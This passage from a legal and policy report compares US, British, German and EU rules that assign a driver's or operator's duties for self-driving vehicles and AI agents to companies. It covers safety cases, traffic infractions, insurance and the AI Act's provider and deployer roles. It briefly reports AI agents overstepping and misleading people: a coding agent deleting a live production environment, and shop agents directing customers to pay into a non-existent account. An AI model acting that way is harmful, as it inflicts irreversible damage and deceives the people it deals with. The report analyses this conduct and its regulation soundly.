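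The case for uniformity is strongest for the system's design and how regulators test it, since it makes little sense for 50 agencies to review the same sensors. The case is weaker for daily operation, where developers will have to deal with local differences anyway because under H.R. 7390 the software is expected to follow each state's traffic laws. A national safety case would work better if states also had a clear power to stop cars that drive badly, and adding operating permits to the list of preserved powers would give them that power.

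### Automated trucks

The division is different for trucks and buses that cross state lines. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration already regulates how companies operate them, including how many hours a driver may work. A federal bill on automated trucks can therefore set conduct rules as well as product rules.

The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a $580 billion transport bill, would require the Department of Transportation to write a standard within two years under which manufacturers show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). This benchmark is more definite than the "unreasonable risk" test in H.R. 7390.

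The bill would also apply the existing rules for drivers to people who operate or monitor automated trucks. Anyone who drives a truck remotely, or stands ready to take over, would need the proper qualifications and licence and have to be in the United States. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. A human operator would have to be on board when the vehicle carries certain hazardous materials or mainly children. A committee would advise on how many trucks one person can safely be responsible for, and that number may determine how much money automation saves.

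The bill would confirm that the existing federal preemption of state truck-safety rules also covers automated trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are meanwhile writing their own rules amid public resistance and lawsuits.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has passed the full House or become law. The headline of Peters and colleagues' article is misleading on this point. The House transportation committee approved the truck provisions in May 2026 as part of the larger bill, by 62 votes to 2. Davis (2026) reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, an article for the advocacy group Transportation for America, that the full House had not debated or voted on that bill by 6 November. Fewer than 20 working days then remained before the new Congress.

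H.R. 7390 is further behind, and in mid-June the two parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee still had not agreed on it. The committee approved a separate vehicle bill without major provisions on automated driving, though committee leaders hoped to add H.R. 7390 to the final transport package. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill for both cars and trucks.

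Bills that have not passed both houses expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their supporters would have to reintroduce them. The truck rules have a better chance of returning than the passenger-car bill. Democrats will control the new House, and Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the transportation committee, has said it will not start from scratch. The 2017 version of the passenger-car bill reached the Senate but never became law, and a related Senate bill got through committee but never received a floor vote. Smith lists disputes over state powers, trucking and forced arbitration among the reasons such bills have failed.

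## How do Britain and Germany give the driver's duties to a company?

Britain gives the driver's duties to two companies. One is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the other for detecting and handling problems during a journey. Germany divides the duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's registered keeper and a human supervisor who can intervene remotely. Both countries use a national statute, so they avoid most of the conflict between federal and state rules found in the United States. However, the core of Britain's statute is not yet in force, and few vehicles have operated under Germany's.

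### Britain's two companies

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must set out the safety standard in a statement of principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

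Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, since the Act doesn't specify which. It remains responsible after the sale, which suits a product that changes with each software update. A public register names the entity for each authorised vehicle, so British police should not struggle to work out whom to hold responsible, as the officers in San Bruno did.

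Besides driving, drivers notice smoke, help passengers who fall ill and call for a tow after a breakdown. When a vehicle travels with nobody on board who could take over, these tasks fall to a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations. Using a driverless vehicle on the road is a crime unless it has both an authorised system and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

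The self-driving entity and the operator must both be competent, financially sound and of good repute. The self-driving entity must keep the system safe, as a manufacturer would, and also answers for traffic violations, which used to be the driver's responsibility. The operator takes over the driver's supervisory duties. The duties of the two companies are therefore not divided along the old line between product rules and conduct rules.

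### The user-in-charge

Some cars will drive themselves only part of the time, for example on motorways. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge*, someone who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light during that time. If the car is already speeding when it returns control, the user is not guilty of that speeding either, as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would.

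There are four exceptions:

- **Ignoring a request to take over.** The car can demand that the user take control within a set period. The immunity ends with that period, unless the offence happens because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of a response.
- **Leaving a badly parked car.** A user who chooses to walk away from a car that has stopped illegally is responsible for where it stands.
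- **Unpaid tolls and road charges.**
- **Tampering.** The user loses the immunity by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment so that the system works outside its authorised places or conditions, or by knowing that someone else has done so.

The user-in-charge still counts as the driver for everything other than the manner of driving. They can't be drunk or unlicensed, for example, because the immunity doesn't cover a driver's condition or qualifications. They also commit an offence if they switch the system on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

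### Breaking traffic law without a driver

Traffic offences are written for people, so the Act compares the vehicle to a human driver. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control. Regulators have to assume that they can prove nothing about this imaginary person's state of mind. Infractions therefore include running a red light, which is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, but not offences that require intent.

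The infraction is not a crime by the vehicle or by the company. It allows the transport secretary to act against the self-driving entity in several ways:

1. A *compliance notice* orders the company to take steps that make similar infractions less likely across all the vehicles it is responsible for.
2. A *redress notice* orders it to put right or compensate for the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users suffered.
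3. A *monetary penalty* is a fine. Regulations will set the maximum and may link it to the company's turnover.
4. The transport secretary can change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. One infraction is legally enough, and a suspicion is enough for a suspension during an inquiry.

The fine could deter a large company more than an American ticket does, because a percentage of its turnover would be harder to absorb than a small fixed sum. The self-driving entity can also appeal against any of these measures to an independent tribunal, a safeguard California's process lacks.

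Prison is mainly a penalty for hiding risks. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, and so does a senior manager who agreed to it. The maximum sentence is five years. It rises to 14 if the information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The bad driving itself leads only to the civil measures above, unless another crime such as corporate manslaughter applies, even though a human who killed someone by driving the same way could go to prison.

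### The insurer pays first

Someone hit by a self-driving car needs compensation before anyone has found the fault in its software. Britain addressed this in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which makes the insurer pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can also claim, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

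The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. An owner who skips a safety-critical software update may lose their own cover, but the insurer still compensates an injured pedestrian.

This moves the hard part of the case from the victim to the insurer. To recover from a manufacturer, the insurer still has to show that the manufacturer was legally liable, which can mean proving a defect in the software. Insurers are better placed to do this than an injured cyclist because they have experts and may see many accidents involving the same system.

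Nobody has yet used the rule. It applies only to vehicles on an official list, and Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported in June that the list was empty. The 2024 Act will replace the list with its own authorisation system.

### Germany's manufacturer, supervisor and keeper

Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, in 2021. A vehicle may drive without a driver only in an operating area that the authorities have approved, and only if the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, has granted a permit for its model.

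The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets a list of technical requirements. For example, the vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules for drivers by itself. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place possible and turn on its hazard lights. When it cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. The manufacturer must also assess the vehicle's risks, protect it from hackers throughout its working life, and offer training to the people who will run it.

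Germany has thus turned the duty to stop at a red light from a conduct rule into a product rule, which requires that the vehicle be able to stop. The provisions that set out these duties have no equivalent of Britain's traffic infraction, so running one red light does not automatically count against a named company. Repeated violations would suggest that the vehicle doesn't meet the requirements, and the KBA could revoke the permit. A legal challenge by the manufacturer would not delay the revocation.

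The *technical supervisor*, who must be a human being, takes over some of the driver's decisions. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. When the vehicle stops because it can't continue legally, it sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also switch off the driving system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact any passengers after an emergency stop.

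The registered keeper, which for a fleet will normally be a company, has the widest duties. It must maintain the vehicle, comply with the traffic rules that are not addressed to drivers, and make sure the supervisor's tasks get done. Kleemann and Arzt point out in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (2021) that a private owner who wants a car for personal use could hardly meet these duties.

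The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries and property damage that arise from the vehicle's operation, as the keeper of an ordinary car is. The only general exception is an event beyond anyone's control, and a software fault doesn't normally qualify, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The supervisor is personally liable only if the victim proves carelessness, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise.

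In Germany, a vehicle's keeper was already liable without fault, so removing the driver made little difference to victims. Germany therefore didn't need a new rule like Britain's 2018 Act.

### A van in front of an ambulance

Suppose that an empty driverless delivery van stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance. A worker in the control room tells it to reverse into a side road, but it doesn't move. Who is responsible depends on what went wrong:

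| Cause | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The software misjudged the street and stopped | The self-driving entity | The manufacturer, if the van lacks a required ability |
| The van received a safe instruction but did not carry it out | The self-driving entity | The manufacturer, on the same condition |
| The control room reacted too late | The operator, and also the self-driving entity unless the delay was the whole cause of an infraction | The supervisor, if careless, and the keeper |
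| The van stayed put because someone was standing behind it | Probably nobody, as far as the refusal goes | Nobody, because the law requires the van to refuse |

In Britain, the van commits an infraction by stopping if a human driver would have committed an offence by stopping there, such as causing an unnecessary obstruction. Failing to follow the control room's instruction is not in itself an infraction, because the worker has no legal power over traffic. A police officer does have that power, and an officer's signal to the van has the same legal force as an order to a driver if the van's equipment could reasonably be expected to detect it. An ambulance crew doesn't normally have this power, so it would need the police or the operator to get the van moved.

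The self-driving entity could avoid the notices and fines for an infraction by blaming the operator, but only if the operator's breach of its own duties "wholly caused" the infraction. That defence fails if, for example, the software chose a bad place to stop and the control room then took four minutes to react. The transport secretary could penalise the self-driving entity for the infraction and the operator for its slow response.

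The German answer is less clear because the law requires the van to stop when it can't continue legally. If the only way to clear a path is to drive over a solid line, the van should stop, propose the manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor's approval. It may therefore obey the law and still block the ambulance, at least until the supervisor answers. The van must also reject the supervisor's instruction if it finds that following it would endanger anyone, so a refusal that looks like a malfunction to the ambulance crew may be the safety system working properly.

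In its 2021 comments on the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, wanted the technical requirements to cover police signals explicitly. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* doesn't include that addition. Its general duty to obey the rules for drivers may cover police signals anyway, but Britain's rule is clearer on this point.

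If the delay harms the patient, compensation is uncertain in both countries. A British redress notice can cover losses to "users of roads", which includes the ambulance crew but perhaps not a patient waiting at home. The insurer has to pay only if an "accident" happened while the van was driving itself. Once amended, the 2018 Act will define driving itself as "travelling" with the system on, and a lawyer could argue that a stationary van isn't travelling. In Germany the patient wouldn't have to show that the keeper was at fault, but would have to prove that the van's operation caused the harm.

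The German patient has one clear advantage in gathering evidence. The keeper must store data, including commands the vehicle received from outside, whenever the supervisor intervenes or the service is disrupted. Someone with a claim arising from the vehicle's operation can demand the relevant data, which should show whether the instruction to reverse arrived. In Britain, access to such data will depend largely on regulations the government has yet to write.

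### When one company holds both roles

The Act does not prevent one company from being both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator. A robotaxi firm that develops its own software and runs its own fleet would probably want both roles.

A company that was both the self-driving entity and the operator would not escape responsibility. If its control room wholly caused an infraction, the transport secretary could penalise it as the operator but not as the self-driving entity. A victim who would otherwise be caught in a long dispute between two companies might prefer this, since the company would have nobody else to blame.

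The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company has a strong reason to find out what went wrong. When two companies are involved, each can defend itself by producing evidence against the other. A self-driving entity that faces a fine for the blocked ambulance will want the operator's staffing records, and the operator will want the software logs. A single company holds both sets of evidence and can choose the explanation that costs it least. For example, it may prefer to blame a slow employee because retraining staff is cheaper than changing the software in every vehicle.

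The Act gives regulators ways to check such an explanation. They can demand documents, require the company to send staff for interview and, with a warrant, search its premises. Independent inspectors can also investigate the cause of an incident, though not who was to blame. These powers matter more when one company has both roles, because the regulator has to do the checking that a rival company would otherwise do. The same would be true if lawmakers extended the model beyond vehicles, since AI developers often run their own systems.

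The "wholly caused" exception covers notices and fines but not the suspension of a vehicle's authorisation. The transport secretary could therefore suspend an authorisation over an infraction that was entirely the operator's fault, although a tribunal could overturn an unreasonable decision.

In Germany, one company can also be both manufacturer and keeper, but the supervisor remains a separate, identifiable person. This ensures that a human makes some of the difficult decisions, but that employee could be blamed for a design that sent too many alerts or too little information. The keeper is strictly liable, so the victim's compensation doesn't depend on what the employee can afford.

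### How far Britain has got

No company can yet be a self-driving entity, because the transport secretary may not authorise any vehicle until both houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. So far the government has published only a draft, which contains ten principles. It was published on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government also asked for evidence on how authorisation, enforcement and incident investigation should work. That call for evidence closed in March 2026, and the government had not responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

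One part is already in force. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, including vehicles on trial. London's first robotaxi service, which the British developer Wayve runs with Uber, did not use this route. Its cars have ordinary private hire licences, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. These licences require a human driver, so the old conduct rules still apply in full.

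A driverless taxi service in London would need a permit from the government and the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. If TfL doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. The London Assembly's transport committee wants TfL to have the licensing power itself. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), it also reports evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services", so the blocked ambulance is a practical and legal concern for the city.

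### What German practice shows

Germany's law is five years old, but there is little evidence of how its division of duties works in a serious accident. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found in May 2026 that driverless vehicles had not entered service in significant numbers. Many cities were running public transport trials, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

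Cars that drive themselves only part of the time have not done much better. Germany has allowed them since 2017, under rules that let drivers look away from the road but require them to take over when the car alerts them. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for such systems, but both announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them, citing high costs and weak demand.

Differences in technical rules between countries seem to be a bigger obstacle than liability. They were the main complaint among the studies and companies that the parliamentary researchers reviewed, because they make it hard to sell enough vehicles to cover development costs. The EU also limited approval for fully driverless vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 a year.

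The keeper's duties add to the cost. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a full inspection every 90 days is disproportionate for vehicles that constantly check themselves, and objects to compulsory test drives for the same reason. Bitkom's members would save money if the government agreed. Self-diagnosis can replace some inspections, but not those needed to find faults that the system can't detect in itself.

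## How does the EU AI Act divide duties over an AI agent, and what does it leave out?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies in all 27 member states, puts most duties on the company that sells an AI agent, fewer on the business that uses it, and none on a private user. It covers AI in general, although it leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle-approval law. It has no equivalent of Britain's traffic infraction, which lets a regulator hold a named company responsible for a single bad act by the machine. Legislators modelled the Act on product safety law, so it mainly regulates how a company builds, tests and documents a system, and how a business supervises it afterwards.

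The most demanding duties apply only to *high-risk systems*, those in categories the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring. An agent's legal position therefore depends heavily on its purpose, which is hard to establish for an agent that can do almost any office job.

### Three roles

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, and is the Act's nearest equivalent to the motorist. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, for every business in the supply chain, including importers.

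For a high-risk agent built on a general-purpose model, the main duties are:

| Role | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. | 53, 55 |
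| System provider | Manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Assess the system before sale, register it, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. | 9–15, 17, 43, 49, 72, 73 |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, stop using it if it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers and other people it affects. | 26 |

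One company can have several roles. If Andon Labs had opened Luna's shop in Berlin, Anthropic would be the model provider. Andon Labs would be both the system provider and the deployer. It would be the system provider because it built the agent around the model and put it into service. The system would be high-risk because Luna hired workers.

The model provider's duties apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. For the most capable models, a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code calls for testing a model both with single questions and as part of an agent that has tools and a goal to pursue over time. Testing it as an agent is useful because a model that answers safely in a chat may behave differently once it can make payments. But the developer cannot foresee every setup, and the customers, who know the setting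 best, usually have less technical expertise.

Article 26 comes closest to a conduct rule because it binds the deployer, meaning whoever uses the agent, but its duties concern how the deployer handles the agent. An employer must monitor how an agent ranks job applicants, for example, while other law determines which grounds for rejecting someone are legal. The European Commission's *Article 26* explicitly leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law unchanged.

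### The new dates

Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit, and a year later for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 14, 25 and 26, which matter most for agents.

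The official reason was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest when the European Parliament's research service last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026.

Some parts of the Act already apply. The ban on certain harmful practices has applied since February 2025, the duties on model providers since August 2025, and the main transparency rules since August 2026.

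A system that is on the market before the new duties start to apply to it can also remain exempt for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that one lawfully sold unit protects later units of the same type and model. This suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but a company that sells agents may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model would probably count as a significant change, so most agents should lose the exemption quickly, although a vendor could still argue that only a component has changed.

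### When a general agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight fields of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, it covers systems for filtering applications, evaluating candidates, or deciding on promotion or dismissal. A system is covered if its *intended purpose* is on the list, and the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

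Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk duties simply by not mentioning recruitment. If a vendor presents its agent as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Nearly any office agent can read a CV, so a general agent is high-risk unless its vendor has ruled out the listed uses.

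The vendor's limits on use also have to be clear, concrete and the same in all its materials. A clause in the terms of service that bans using the product for recruitment does not help if the product's examples or marketing promote that use.

The reading is sensible because vendors would otherwise benefit from being vague, but it stretches the Act's wording. A company that never thought about recruitment has hardly "intended" it, and a vendor could make that argument in court. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. They are also still a draft. The compliance-software company Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, and it does not seem to have adopted one as of early December.

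The Act also exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. This exception would rarely apply to an agent that ranks people, because any listed system that profiles individuals remains high-risk.

### An office agent and 400 job applications

A logistics firm buys a general office agent that summarises documents, answers email and fills in spreadsheets. When the firm has 400 applications for a warehouse manager's job, someone in personnel connects the agent to the inbox and tells it to rank the applicants and reject the bottom half. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF, uses a similar case to show that an agent's classification can change with the task it is given.

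The ranking is a high-risk use, so somebody has to meet the provider's duties. Article 25 determines whether that is the vendor or the firm. A customer becomes the provider in three situations: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, it substantially modifies one, or it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The last of these could apply here, depending on what the vendor has told its customers:

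| The vendor's materials | Provider of the ranking system | What the vendor owes the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do any office work | The vendor | A system that meets all the high-risk requirements |
| The terms ban recruitment, but a sales video shows the agent sorting CVs | The vendor | The same |
| The agent is only for summarising documents, with no mention of high-risk uses | Probably the firm | Documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing |
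| Every document clearly rules out high-risk uses | The firm | No help under Article 25(2) |

In the first two cases the firm is only a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, appoint someone to oversee the ranking and tell the applicants about the system. In the other two it is both provider and deployer, so it must also produce a risk-management system, technical documentation and an assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements. It can do the assessment itself, since recruitment systems don't need an outside inspector. But it has never seen how the agent works inside and may not have any software engineers.

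When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original vendor stops being that system's provider but must cooperate closely with the customer. An amendment in the Omnibus specifies that this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendment also adds a fine for breaches, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

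The vendor has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor of a general agent needs much the same statement to keep its own product out of the high-risk category. Any well-advised vendor will therefore include the statement, so the cooperation duty will seldom help a firm like this one. The duty will matter more to companies that rebrand or modify a product that was already high-risk.

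This rule is fair to the vendor, which warned its customers and may have earned very little from the sale. The difficulty of complying could also do some good, because a firm that understood its position would stop using the office agent for recruitment and buy a product whose provider had already done the compliance work. But someone who has never heard of Article 25 may make the firm a provider by typing a single instruction.

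A single instruction might not count as a change of purpose. The guidelines contrast the intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as a use outside that purpose. A customer who has the agent rank applicants for one afternoon might be misusing it, while one who makes it a permanent part of recruitment would be changing its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should distinguish the two. If regulators treated every such use as misuse, the system would never become high-risk and nobody would owe the applicants anything under these rules, an outcome the legislators can hardly have wanted.

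### Who supervises the companies

National market surveillance authorities, which also check whether products such as toys and machines meet EU rules, normally enforce the Act for AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A company that makes both the model and the agent would therefore have two regulators for what customers see as one product, so the original Act already let the AI Office supervise the agent as well.

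The Omnibus amended Article 75(1) to expressly make the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, including those whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and require it to preserve data. Under Article 75c, it can impose fines, and also periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

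National authorities still supervise the exceptions, which are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

A single supervisor with access to both the model and the software around it can check a company's account of what went wrong, which reduces the problem that arises in Britain when one company is both self-driving entity and operator. But the AI Office's power extends to a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. If the logistics firm's agent comes from a vendor that also built the model, the AI Office supervises the vendor and a national authority supervises the firm. If the firm becomes the provider under Article 25, the national authority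 would probably take over supervision of that system too.

A national authority that suspects the vendor of an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. It may reply sooner, but four months is a long time when an agent is rejecting applicants every day. By comparison, California's DMV restricted Waymo within about a week of the freeway incidents. The AI Office will also need specialists in several fields, and the Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" without giving a figure.

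### Private users have no duties

Unlike a traffic code, which binds private drivers as much as bus companies, the AI Act does not bind private users. Its definition of a deployer, as quoted by the VDE, a German engineering association, excludes anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states more broadly in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the rules do not affect private use.

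For most household tasks this is reasonable. Few people want to keep six months of logs because an agent booked their holiday, and the company that sold the agent still has its own duties. But some private uses affect other people as much as business uses do. For example, a parent might ask an agent to screen 50 applicants for a nanny job. If a nursery screened job applicants this way, they would be entitled to human oversight and to notice that the nursery was using a high-risk system, but the nanny applicants probably have neither right against the parent.

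Article 25 applies to "other third parties" as well as deployers, so on a literal reading a parent who used an ordinary agent in this way could become the provider of a high-risk system. But authorities are unlikely to demand technical documentation from a household, so in practice the nanny's protection under the Act depends on whether the vendor's product was high-risk from the start.

### The stop button

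Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that these rules assume a person can follow what the system is doing and reverse it. An agent may act faster than anyone can read, and an order or payment may be impossible to take back. They report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage in part of Amazon's cloud service. Pressing stop after the deletion would not have helped, because there was no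 safe state left to return to.

The objection is strong for a coding or trading agent, but most of those agents are not on the high-risk list. Decisions about jobs, loans and school places can usually wait an hour. The vendor of a recruitment agent could let it draft rejections but require a person's approval before it sends them. Article 14 already requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could insist on a pause before any act the firm cannot undo. If a provider cannot make an agent controllable in this way, it presumably may not sell the agent for a high-risk use.

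Ensuring that the person can follow the agent's reasoning is harder. A personnel officer who receives 200 rejections with a plausible reason for each will probably approve them all. Article 14 requires only that the system enable people to remain aware of this tendency to trust a machine too much. Checking a random sample of 20 applications from scratch would catch more errors than glancing at all 200, but the Act doesn't specify either method, and the standard that might isn't finished.

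Germany's rules for driverless vehicles specify when the vehicle must wait for its human supervisor, whereas the AI Act leaves each provider to work out which of an agent's acts need a human decision. That flexibility is hard to avoid in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, but it means a deployer can meet the Act's formal requirements with oversight that achieves little.

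Gardhouse and Oueslati would rely more on technical controls, such as software that detects and automatically logs unusual behaviour. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg similarly want to shift oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents and their tools. A control there could block a payment before it left the company, which a person reading the log afterwards could not do.

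### Agents that start other agents

An agent may split a large task and hand the parts to other agents. The logistics firm's office agent might start one sub-agent to read the CVs, another to search for the applicants online and a third to write the rejections. Nobody at the vendor or the firm specified these sub-agents, and each seems fairly harmless by itself.

The draft guidelines partly address the problem. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that they treat several AI systems within a larger one as a single system when deciding whether it is high-risk, so that a vendor can't escape the rules by splitting its product. Arthur Cox, another law firm, adds in *EU AI Act* that this also applies to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The three sub-agents would therefore count as one recruitment system.

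Slaughter and May object that the guidelines still do not establish where a system begins and ends. For example, if the office agent pays another firm's agent to check references, the second agent might be part of the recruitment system or a separate service. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a system, tool or service for it. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not suppliers that an agent finds during a task.

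The rules on modification have a similar weakness. Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and a modification is substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee it. If an agent reorganises itself in a way nobody planned, no customer has modified anything. The most natural conclusion is that the original provider remains responsible, since it sold a product that could do this. A careful provider could limit the sub-agents an agent may start and include them in its assessment. The Act does not clearly require such a limit, although the duty to manage foreseeable risks in Article 9 gives some support for one.

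*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, warns that delegation between agents sharply increases the number of parties who might be responsible for a harm. It recommends shifting responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous, as British law does for self-driving cars. The AI Act's roles don't vary with autonomy, so a firm that approves an agent's every step and one that lets it run for a week are both deployers with the same duties.

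### Agents outside the high-risk list

Most of what Luna and the vending-machine agents did would not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its high-risk list covers hiring and dismissal, but not setting prices, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers or telling customers to pay into an account that doesn't exist. Most of the duties in the table above, other than the model provider's, would not apply to these activities.

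A few rules still apply to every agent. Under Article 50, a provider must design an agent that deals directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff must disclose that it is AI, but the Act doesn't require it to keep its promises or remember what it offered. If the supplier also uses an agent, there may be no human to inform. Providers and deployers must also support their employees' knowledge of AI, but the Omnibus weakened this duty by clarifying that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

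Article 5 bans some practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Omnibus added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so producing an image by accident does not break the rule.

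This ban is a useful precedent because it targets a particular harmful act and gives the developer and the user different duties to prevent it, whether or not the system is high-risk. Legislators could treat other acts the same way, such as an agent's false statements about a price. But they would have to do so one act at a time, and they added this ban only after such apps had become widespread.

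The term "Agentic AI" appears in the Omnibus only under the heading of emerging technologies, in a list of codes that describe what outside inspectors are qualified to assess.

### Does the Act regulate the wrong thing?

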